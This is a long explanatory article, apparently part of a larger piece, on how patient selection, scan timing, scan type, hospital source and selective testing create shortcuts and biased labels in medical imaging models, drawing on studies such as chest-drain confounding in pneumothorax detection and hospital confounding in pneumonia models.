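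The number of images is an imperfect measure of illness, because a patient with ten scans may be very ill, or may visit often and have a cautious doctor. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) separates the patient's visit from the clinician's decision whether to measure anything. In All of Us, a large US research programme, the typical patient with at least one glucose record had glucose measured at only 9.1% of outpatient visits.

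### Scans taken after treatment began

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. They then take more X-rays to check the drain and see whether the lung has re-expanded. If a patient has one X-ray before the drain and four after it, 80% of that patient's images in an archive show the treatment.

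In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH-CXR14 test set had a chest drain. A radiologist had reviewed an existing model's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains and measured the model's performance on each group. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

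The overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did much worse on patients who had not yet been treated, when a pneumothorax can still kill and a model that detects it is useful. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a single label covers subgroups that look different and the average conceals poor performance on one of them.

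Newer and larger models still have this problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large models trained on huge image collections and then adapted to particular tasks. In their data, 74% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a chest tube, compared with 11% of those without. When they trained only a simple classifier on top of each unchanged model, the best one detected 96.7% of the smallest pneumothoraces that had a tube. For the smallest ones without a tube, all eight did no better than guessing. Retraining the whole model helped, but the best still detected only 72% of these cases.

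They also asked the models to outline the pneumothorax, and a tube gave no advantage. The outlines of small pneumothoraces were poor with or without one. This supports the view that the classifiers had been recognising the tube and not the edge of the lung. However, the dataset had only 138 small untreated cases, so the evidence on them is thin.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, found a much smaller gap. They tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, on NIH-CXR14 and measured an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. One possible reason is that they divided the healthy images by drain as well as the diseased ones. If every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help a model distinguish diseased images from healthy ones, so a model that relies on drains may perform similarly on both groups.

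Unreliable drain labels are another possible reason for the small gap. A program labelled the images without a pneumothorax and marked 46% of them as having a drain, which seems far too many compared with the 11% in Li and colleagues' data. It also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled as having none. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains, and the pattern of the model's confidence across its layers did suggest a shortcut.

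Drains can also make a model's accuracy differ between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), models detected pneumothorax with different accuracy in men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes.

### Counting back from the diagnosis

A case-control study compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls). According to *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, researchers developed the design for situations where data on each person were expensive to collect. It remains popular for studies that use medical databases, where the data already exist. For example, a developer who wants to detect pancreatic cancer early can find everyone with the diagnosis and collect their CT scans from the year before it.

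The weakness of building a dataset by counting back from diagnosis is that nobody knows the diagnosis date when the scan takes place. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, call the resulting error temporal bias. Signs of disease are strongest shortly before diagnosis, so such a dataset makes them look more useful than they would be to a doctor who sees the patient at an ordinary moment.

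Suppose a model finds 80% of tumours on scans from the last six months before diagnosis, 40% on scans from six months to two years before, and 10% on scans from two to five years before. A developer who collects only scans from the last six months will report a sensitivity of 80%. A hospital that runs the model on scans spread evenly over the five years before diagnosis will find 26% of tumours. In practice, more scans are taken close to diagnosis, because symptoms get worse and lead to scans. The hospital's figure would therefore be higher than 26%, but the increase would come from scans ordered when doctors already suspected something.

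Cases and controls may also have been scanned for different reasons. A CT scan three months before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer may have been ordered because of weight loss that the tumour caused. If the control was scanned after a car accident, the model can tell the two apart by the reason for the scan. Matching cases and controls by age and sex does not remove this difference.

Both problems can affect models that look for cancer in scans taken before diagnosis. Developers count back from diagnosis because few people in any ordinary group of patients develop a rare cancer, so following everyone forward would take an enormous archive. They can still choose controls whose doctors ordered scans for similar reasons. They can also report sensitivity separately for each interval before diagnosis, because a single accuracy figure means little without the distribution of those intervals.

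Direct measurements of the effect are easier to find for other tests. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that often comes and goes, and researchers have trained models to identify people who have it from an electrocardiogram recorded while their heartbeat is normal. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm*, a review by Mrak, Naji and Dinevski (2026), describes one such model with an AUROC of 0.87 overall and about 0.90 when the recording was within 30 days of a documented episode.

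Lübberstedt and colleagues started instead from a stretch of blood results and looked ahead up to 720 days. For cardiovascular disease, the AUROC was 0.787 when they counted only diagnoses in the first ten days and 0.682 when they counted all 720. Some of the blood tests may have been part of the investigation that led to an early diagnosis. To check, the researchers removed every complication recorded within 90 days of the blood results. The AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.589 for type 2 diabetes but hardly changed for death.

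Removing early events also removes some people at long-term risk. Of the kidney disease cases that the 90-day rule excluded, 42% had another episode later. Losing these patients explains part of the fall in accuracy for such diseases.

### How often people are screened

Screening programmes fix the date of a scan in advance, which removes the influence of symptoms but introduces length-time bias. Slow-growing tumours are over-represented because they have a longer silent stage, when a scan can find them but the patient feels nothing. Suppose 100 people develop a slow tumour with a silent stage of two years, and another 100 develop a fast tumour with a silent stage of three months. A perfect annual scan finds all the slow tumours but only about 25 of the fast ones, so 80% of the tumours in the programme's archive are slow, although the true share is half. The other 75 people with fast tumours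 develop symptoms between scans, and their images go into the records of whichever hospital they visit.

Lead-time bias occurs when earlier diagnosis makes survival look longer. If a woman dies of cancer at 70, and symptoms would have led to a diagnosis at 68, a screening scan at 66 increases her survival after diagnosis from two years to four without lengthening her life. A model that predicts survival from scans will learn to associate images from screening programmes with longer survival, and some of that difference will come only from earlier diagnosis.

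In *Hepatocellular Carcinoma Screening in a Contemporary Cohort of At-Risk Patients*, Daher, Seif El Dahan and colleagues (2024) estimated both biases in 1,313 people with liver cancer at two Dallas health systems. Median survival was 37.0 months for patients whose cancer was found by screening and 19.0 months for the others. The screened group's median fell to 31.4 months when the team assumed that screening found tumours five months early on average. Unadjusted five-year survival was 32% in the screened group and 8% in the other. Adjusting for both biases lowered the screened group's rate to 26%. Most of the advantage remained, probably because more of the screened patients had an early-stage tumour that surgeons could remove or destroy.

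Tumours in the screened group did not grow more slowly, although the theory of length-time bias predicts that they would. The median time for a tumour to double in size was 3.8 months in the screened group and 5.6 months in the unscreened group, so the screened tumours if anything grew faster, though the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is a weak test because only 142 patients had the required two scans before treatment, which excluded patients whose doctors treated them at once. Also, three quarters of the cancers in the unscreened group were found by chance, so few were found because of symptoms.

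### When the rules for ordering change

What a model learns from timing depends on how the hospital worked when it collected the data. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a model of bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in a large vein) performed better when it received a marker for each missing measurement than when the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. According to the study, however, the marker can lose its meaning. If a hospital starts to require nurses to tick a box for every routine check, an empty box no longer suggests that the patient seemed well. Similarly, a hospital that began to take blood from all its inpatients at 4 am would weaken the link between a 4 am test and death.

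Treatments also change over time. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives the example of COVID-19 images from 2020, when doctors had few or no effective treatments. The images in NIH-CXR14 date from 1992 to 2015, so a model trained on them learns from patients whom doctors selected and treated under rules that changed over that period.

Lübberstedt and colleagues checked for such drift in 26 years of records. The mean AUROC was 0.72 before 2013, 0.66 from 2013 to 2018 and 0.75 from 2019 onward, with no steady decline. But they had assigned patients to the training and test sets at random, so the model was trained on data from all three periods. A model installed in a hospital has been trained only on past data, so a fair test would train on the earlier years and test on the later ones.

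## How does the type of scan reveal why it was ordered?

Doctors' suspicions affect which scan they choose, which machine they send the patient to and what staff draw on the image. A chest CT uses more radiation than an X-ray, so doctors order one only if the standard X-ray isn't enough for a diagnosis, as *Do Lateral Views Help Automated Chest X-ray Predictions?* (2019) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists things that clinicians add to images, including ink circles around suspicious moles, rulers beside them and measuring crosses on ultrasound images. Ink around a mole shows that a dermatologist was worried about it, so a model can use the ink to predict cancer rather well in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease.

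### The bedside chest X-ray

For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back, which gives a posteroanterior (PA) view. For a bedside X-ray, staff put the detector behind the patient's back and take the image from the front with a portable machine, which gives an anteroposterior (AP) view. In the AP view, the heart appears larger because it is further from the detector, and the shoulder blades overlap the lungs, according to *Hybrid Deep Learning for Detecting Lung Diseases from X-ray Images* (2020). The word "AP" or "portable" is often visible on the image.

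A model can therefore infer something about how ill the patient was from the view alone. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) found that, for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), AP images were hard for a model to classify when the patient was healthy and easy when the patient had the disease. A model that treats the AP view as evidence of disease would show this pattern, because it would raise false alarms for healthy patients X-rayed in bed. For another condition, however, AP images were hard when the disease was present.

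In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested an extreme case. They selected images from PadChest, the Spanish collection, so that every patient with an enlarged heart had an AP image and every healthy patient had a PA image. A model trained on them reached 97.9% accuracy on new images with the same link. When the researchers swapped the views, so that the enlarged hearts were on PA images, accuracy fell to about 40%. No real archive has so perfect a link, and the swapped test is also harder because a normal heart looks enlarged on an AP image.

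### Hip fractures at Mount Sinai

Older patients with sudden hip pain normally have an X-ray first, and an MRI only if the X-ray shows no clear break but the doctor still suspects one. An archive of hip MRIs will so contain few obvious fractures. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues studied hip X-rays and asked how much of a model's apparent skill at detecting fractures could come from the circumstances of the scan.

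They collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken between 2008 and 2016 from 9,024 patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% of the images (779) came from examinations whose reports described a fracture. They passed each image through a neural network trained to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and condensed the output to ten numbers. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict one fact at a time from those numbers.

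The AI model predicted 20 variables from the hip image, all better than chance. They were fracture, five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 process variables, which describe how care was delivered. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and 0.78 for fracture. A hip bone doesn't show whether an order was urgent, so the AI model probably inferred it from the machine and the kind of patient. The process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that.

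To find out whether the 0.78 came from seeing fractures, the team left the model as it was and changed the patients on whom they tested it:

1. They took the 207 test images with a fracture and treated the other 5,763 as possible controls.
2. They measured how different each fracture image was from each possible control, using Gower's method. This gives each variable a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and averages the scores. If ages in the data span 80 years, an age gap of eight years scores 0.1, and a different scanner scores 1.
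3. For each fracture image they kept the closest control and removed it from the pool, so that no control was used twice.
4. They ran the model on the resulting set of just over 400 images, half of them with fractures.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman fell, broke her hip and had a priority X-ray on an emergency department scanner. Her control would be a woman of about the same age who also fell and had a priority X-ray on the same scanner, but whose hip was intact. If the matching works, recognising the scanner no longer helps the model, and it has to detect the break.

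| How the team chose the controls | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| No selection (all test images) | 0.78 |
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. The random controls show that neither the smaller test set nor its higher share of fractures caused the drop. Matching on age and sex alone, the more usual precaution, would have missed nearly all the problem. Once the patients were also matched on pain and falls, the odds of fracture became equal on the two busiest scanners, which fits with staff sending patients to different machines according to their symptoms.

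The model was a weak fracture detector. The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased thin fracture lines, and only 572 of the training images had a fracture. The ten numbers kept 68% of the variation in the network's output. The experiment shows that a model can reach an AUROC of 0.78 without detecting fractures, but a better detector may not depend on such shortcuts.

The same paper contains a counterexample, a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on it, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, 12% of which showed a fracture, and had corrected many labels by hand. Their model first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which cut off the edges of the image, where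 scanner markings tend to be. All the patients came from emergency departments, so the model had less variation in the process to exploit.

Gale's model probably detected fractures rather than relying on a hidden shortcut. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, and the matched test could have missed a shortcut that nobody recorded. But such a shortcut could explain an AUROC of 0.99 only if it separated broken hips from intact ones almost perfectly, which seems unlikely in a single type of department.

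### Recognising the hospital

When developers pool images from several hospitals, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut to predict disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels also differed because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

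A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. The network could also identify the hospital without the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could improve its predictions by recognising the department.

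A pneumonia model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled figure is higher because the AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it, and in nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that scored each image only by its hospital's average pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861.

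Zech and colleagues then tested this directly by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
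| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the model appeared to do on their own patients. In Indiana, where knowing the hospital didn't help, the model did no better as those differences grew, and possibly did worse. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is much stronger evidence.

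### COVID-19 datasets

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were public in early 2020, and many developers combined them with older images of other people. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reproduced this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took X-rays of infected patients from a collection of 408 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and X-rays of uninfected patients from NIH-CXR14. Every systematic difference between the two sources, such as the lettering or the cropping, was therefore also a difference between infected and uninfected patients. A model trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from elsewhere.

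The researchers expected a second dataset, with both groups from the same region of Spain, to be safer. A model trained on it had an AUROC of 0.995 internally but only 0.70 externally. The COVID-19 images came from several hospitals during the pandemic, while the others came from one hospital in earlier years, and 58.1% of the COVID-19 images were AP views compared with 4.7% of the others. In the first dataset, AP views were less common among the COVID-19 images (26%) than among the rest (40%). A model that had learned to use the view to identify COVID-19 in one dataset would therefore be misled in the other.

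DeGrave and colleagues also edited images to see what the models relied on. Swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and an uninfected one shifted the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the predicted likelihood of COVID-19. The models had also learned something about the disease. A second type of network, trained to turn uninfected X-rays into COVID-19 ones, added cloudy areas to the lungs but also altered the markers and the image borders.

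Some other datasets had worse mismatches. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. A model could then do well by telling children from adults. More careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. These networks could separate infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still have other shortcuts, such as the view from which the x-ray was taken.

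### Do current models still recognise the source?

The networks in these studies are now old, and some of the images were plainly marked. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros proposed *Name That Dataset*, a test in which a model has to identify which collection an ordinary photograph comes from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) applied the test to four large chest X-ray collections, three American and one Spanish. Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each, converted them to one format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the top corners, where markers usually are. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The best network had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed images and false alarms, of 99.3%.

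They then removed more of the image. With only the heart and lungs visible the score was 99.0%, and with only the outlines of the organs it was 88.6%. Outlines contain no lettering and no trace of the scanner's contrast, so they must differ for some other reason. The patients' age, build and posture are likely reasons, and all of these depend on whom doctors scanned and how. The best network, a ResNet50, is a design from 2015, and it outscored the newer vision transformer on every version of the images, so the information is evidently easy to find.

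Large pretrained models also pick up information about where an X-ray was taken and on which scanner. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 public models, some trained on medical images and some on ordinary photographs. Each model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that developers use to build diagnostic tools. From the embeddings of X-rays from 79 American sites, a simple classifier identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for the same kind of guess. The institution was much harder to identify than in Zech's three-hospital test, though there were many more to choose from and the classifier was simpler.

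The team also asked whether different models consider the same X-rays similar. Their agreement about an image depended mainly on which dataset it came from. Taken separately, the dataset explained 48% of the variation in agreement, the view 36% and the medical findings 10%. These shares overlap because some datasets consist mostly of one view. After accounting for the other factors, the dataset still explained 14% and the findings less than 1%.

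Brain MRI has the same problem, according to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), which traces the failure of large pretrained models on new datasets to the way they encode each dataset's images. We have less evidence about models that answer questions in words. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measured how much such models' answers depend on the X-ray. On this measure, MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, scored 46.8 for PA images and 30.9 for AP images, and the other models that used the image also scored lower for AP. The two views showed different mixtures of diseases, which may explain part of the gap. If the rest is real, these models rely less on the image for sicker patients.

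None of these tests shows that a model uses the source when it makes a diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, notes that information about scanners and hospitals may be present in an embedding without affecting the prediction. To show that the information does affect the prediction, researchers have to break the link between source and disease, as Badgeley's matching and Zhang's swapped views did. The recent tests therefore establish that current models could still use shortcuts, but provide much less evidence about how often they do.

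### When the signal is useful and when it fails

An AP view or a priority order helps predict a patient's risk. If 41% of ward patients with a portable X-ray have pneumonia and 33% of emergency patients do, a model that ignores the department will underestimate risk for ward patients and overestimate it for emergency patients. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a system working without a clinician can benefit from such variables. Developers who force a model to ignore the scanner may therefore remove useful information, because the choice of scanner can reflect disease severity and where the patient was referred from.

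A scanner's effect on an image is easier to separate from differences between patients when the same tissue sample has been scanned on several machines. The review describes ScanGen, a method that trains a model to treat digital images of one sample from different scanners alike. With ScanGen, the AUROC for predicting a mutation in the cancer gene EGFR rose from 0.738 to 0.768, and the variation in predictions between scanners fell by about two thirds. The scanner carried no information about the patient, so the model lost nothing useful by ignoring it. Patients are rarely scanned on several machines for comparison, so the two effects can't be separated as cleanly in an archive of ordinary X-rays.

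The type of scan, like the timing of a test, stops being a reliable guide when ordering practice changes. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 bedside X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and 1,000 standing X-rays, of which 50 do. A model that uses only the type of X-ray will predict a 30% risk for the first group and 5% for the second, and will be right on average. If the hospital then buys more portable machines and X-rays everyone in bed, the model will predict 600 cases among 2,000 similar patients, although only 350 have pneumonia. A new scanner in the emergency department or a different rule for marking orders as urgent could have a similar effect.

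Using the reason for a scan to make predictions also fails when the clinician already knows that reason. Suppose a doctor hears that a patient has fallen, orders a priority X-ray and puts the risk of a fracture at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The model's result suggests multiplying the odds by four, and the doctor, assuming the result is based on the bone, arrives at even odds, or 50%. If the model only recognised a priority order on an emergency scanner, the doctor has counted the same evidence twice and the risk is still 20%.

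Badgeley's team simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together, which could account for the overlap. The loss is small, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Double counting mostly makes the predicted risks too extreme, which would worsen calibration.

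A model that relies on how a scan was ordered is most dangerous for patients whose disease nobody suspects. A woman whose broken hip causes little pain may have a routine outpatient X-ray, on a machine rarely used for patients with fractures. The model will give her a low score because her doctor wasn't worried, so it will be least useful for the patients who most need a second reader. Testing at another hospital may not expose the fault. Zech and colleagues point out that a model which associates portable X-rays with pneumonia could do well in many hospitals, because sicker patients have portable X-rays nearly everywhere.

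## How does selection get into the labels?

If a woman whose broken hip causes little pain never has an X-ray, the hospital's records will not show her fracture, and a developer who uses them has to decide how to handle patients like her. Her doctor's decision to test determines whether anyone learns the truth, a problem that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named "selective labels" in 2017. Bail is a standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant would miss the trial only if a judge releases them. Treatment can also hide an outcome. According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which deals with predicting neurological recovery, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone can observe.

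### Dropping the untested or calling them healthy

Developers usually either drop untested people or label them negative. Suppose 1,000 people have identical medical records and 100 of them are ill, so the true risk is 10%. Doctors test 300 of the 1,000, including 80 of the ill. If the developer drops the untested people, the model learns a risk of 27% (80 of 300). If the developer labels them negative, the model learns a risk of 8% (80 of 1,000).

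Write T=1 for a person who had the test, and assume that the test is always right. The two estimates are then:

risk after dropping the untested = P(Y=1 | X) × P(T=1 | X, Y=1) / P(T=1 | X)

risk after calling them healthy = P(Y=1 | X) × P(T=1 | X, Y=1)

Dropping untested people overestimates the disease rate when doctors choose well whom to test, while calling them healthy underestimates it when doctors miss many cases. If doctors had picked the 300 people at random, they would have found about 30 of the 100 ill people. Dropping the untested would then give the correct rate of 10%, while calling them healthy would give 3%. If the 300 had included all 100 ill people, calling the rest healthy would give the correct 10%, while dropping them would give 33%.

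Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, studied 54,746 women under 45 in UK Biobank, of whom 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those tested. The UK invites women for mammograms from the age of 50, so many women in their early forties were tested because they reached that age during the study. Younger women seldom have a mammogram without a particular reason, such as a family history. When Balachandar and colleagues fitted their model without information on how common the disease is, it learned that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls. The tested women show this pattern, but the true risk keeps rising.

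Treating the women without a mammogram as healthy would have been no safer. Only 0.05% of them had a recorded diagnosis, but a diagnosis nearly always requires a test, so the low rate is weak evidence that they were healthy. Balachandar and colleagues also tried simpler models, some trained only on tested women and some that counted untested women as negative. These either learned an implausible age trend or predicted less well.

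*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) compared counting untested people as negative with dropping them from the training data, using simulated data in which it was known who was ill. A quarter of the people were tested, and the group with half as much illness was twice as likely to be tested. The median AUROC was 0.657 when untested people were counted as negative and 0.815 when they were dropped. The simulation favoured dropping them, because the data included everything that affected both testing and illness. In practice, doctors can also decide whom to test based on things they notice but don't record.

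The researchers then used the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so they treated the recorded diagnoses as true and hid some of them to imitate selective testing. The model trained only on tested patients had a median AUROC no higher than 0.593, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. Both figures are low, but the comparison suggests that excluding untested patients reduces performance more in real records than in the simulation.

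### Unequal testing

Many developers call the untested negative because a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the few who get tested. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, asked what happens when that practice meets groups with different testing rates. Their analysis has five variables:

- A is the patient's group, such as race, sex or hospital.
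- X is what the model receives about the patient.
- T is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise.
- Y is the true condition, which nobody observes directly.
- Ỹ is the recorded label. It equals Y for tested patients and 0 for everyone else.

Both A and X can influence T, so two patients with the same symptoms may have different chances of being tested. Chang and colleagues also assume that X includes every direct cause of the disease.

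They define disparate censorship as a difference in overall testing rates, P₀(T=1) ≠ P₁(T=1), where the subscript is the group. Undertesting compares people at the same risk r. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P₀(T=1 | r) − P₁(T=1 | r)) dr > 0

In words, within some range of risk, people in group 1 are less likely to have the test. Undertesting and unequal testing rates can each occur without the other. If doctors apply one threshold to everyone and one group is sicker, the testing rates differ but neither group is undertested. If doctors test 20% of both groups although one is sicker, the rates are equal and the sicker group is undertested. Undertesting doesn't harm the labels if everyone who goes untested is healthy.

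To see whether testing rates differ in practice, Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital that many medical AI researchers use.

| Test | Admissions of white patients with the test | Admissions of Black patients with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 73.7% | 68.2% |
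| Basic metabolic panel | 71.3% | 63.7% |
| Chest X-ray (2011–2016 only) | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| Blood culture | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| Arterial blood gas | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Troponin T (heart damage) | 8.7% | 8.6% |

Black patients had significantly lower testing rates for seven of the nine tests, all except troponin and a test for blood clots. These rates are not adjusted for how ill the patients were, so they establish disparate censorship but not undertesting. The gap is smaller for chest X-rays than for blood tests. Blood cultures matter despite their low rates because many definitions of sepsis require one, so patients without a culture count as negative under those definitions. If sepsis were equally common in both groups and doctors ordered cultures regardless of who had it, the records would show 14% less sepsis among Black patients.

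### When unequal testing leads to unequal accuracy

Chang and colleagues considered three settings and measured the difference between groups in two ways. They compared the AUROC within each group, and they calculated how often an ill patient from one group scores above a healthy patient from the other.

In the first, the groups have the same distribution of X, and the same X implies the same risk in both. The model then cannot tell the groups apart. Missing diagnoses in one group distort the model's scores equally for both, so performance does not differ between them, however unequal the testing. Both groups may still get a worse model than full testing would have produced.

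In the second setting, X differs between the groups but implies the same risk in both. For example, high blood pressure may be more common in one group but equally dangerous in either. The effect on the model's ranking then depends on which group is undertested. Suppose most patients with a risk score of 6 come from the low-risk group and always have the test, while most patients with a score of 6.5 come from the high-risk group and seldom have it. The recorded rate of disease will be higher at 6 than at 6.5, and the model will rank the patients in the wrong order. If doctors undertest the low-risk group instead, the missing diagnoses are concentrated at lower scores, so recorded disease still increases with the score and the model ranks the patients correctly.

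The researchers checked this with simulated patients who each had ten features. A patient was ill if a score computed from the features reached 5. Doctors tested everyone above a threshold and 5% of the rest. The researchers varied the threshold for each group, trained models on the recorded labels and measured the models' AUROC against the true labels.

| Testing threshold, low-risk group | Testing threshold, high-risk group | AUROC, low-risk group | AUROC, high-risk group |
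|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.974 | 0.984 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.952 | 0.970 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.850 | 0.900 |

The worst result came from undertesting only the high-risk group. Undertesting both groups missed more cases but did much less damage, because the errors then followed a similar pattern in each. The AUROC also fell further in the fully tested group (by 0.133) than in the undertested one (by 0.090), since both share one model. Checking only the undertested group could therefore underestimate the effects of undertesting. The sizes of these effects don't carry over to rare diseases, though, because the simulated disease was very common. At the highest threshold, 68% of the high-risk group were ill but labeled negative.

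In the third setting, the groups have the same features X, but those features imply different risks in each group. Heart attacks, for instance, can cause different symptoms in women and men. The theory predicts no gap if doctors order tests in each group based on the signs that determine the disease in that group. A gap can appear if doctors look for the symptoms typical of men in everyone. In the simulation, the gap widened as the groups differed more in how the features determined illness. In one series with the strictest threshold for the undertested group, that group's AUROC fell as low as 0.710, while the other group's stayed at 0.977.

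That series also includes runs in which the two groups were identical, yet the undertested group had an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.977. This seems to contradict the result from the first setting. The results probably differ because models in the third setting received the patient's group as an input, so they could wrongly learn from the missing diagnoses that one group was healthier.

### Two identical groups

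Suppose that two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. In group A, 80 of the ill people are tested, and in group B, 50 are. If everyone else is recorded as healthy, the recorded prevalence is 8% in A and 5% in B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart estimates 6.5% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both. A model that can tell them apart, perhaps by recognising which hospital took an X-ray, estimates a higher risk for A, although the true prevalence is 10% in both.

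Ordinary checks would not expose the error, because diagnoses are missing from the test set in the same way. For every 100 people in group B, the model predicts five cases and the records contain five, so the model appears perfectly calibrated in both groups.

Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can create a feedback loop if hospitals use its scores to decide whom to test. Suppose the number of ill people found in a group is proportional to the number of tests it gets. If the hospital divides its tests between the groups in the same ratio as the scores, 8 to 5, it will again find 80 ill people in A and 50 in B. The next model will learn the same false difference, and the new data will seem to confirm the old model. If the hospital also moves a tenth of group B's tests to group A, it will find 85 and 45. The next model will then estimate 8.5% and 4.5%, which will seem to justify moving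 more tests. The simulation trained each model only once, so it doesn't show how fast such a loop would run in a hospital, where doctors can also overrule the scores.

### Labels that need a biopsy

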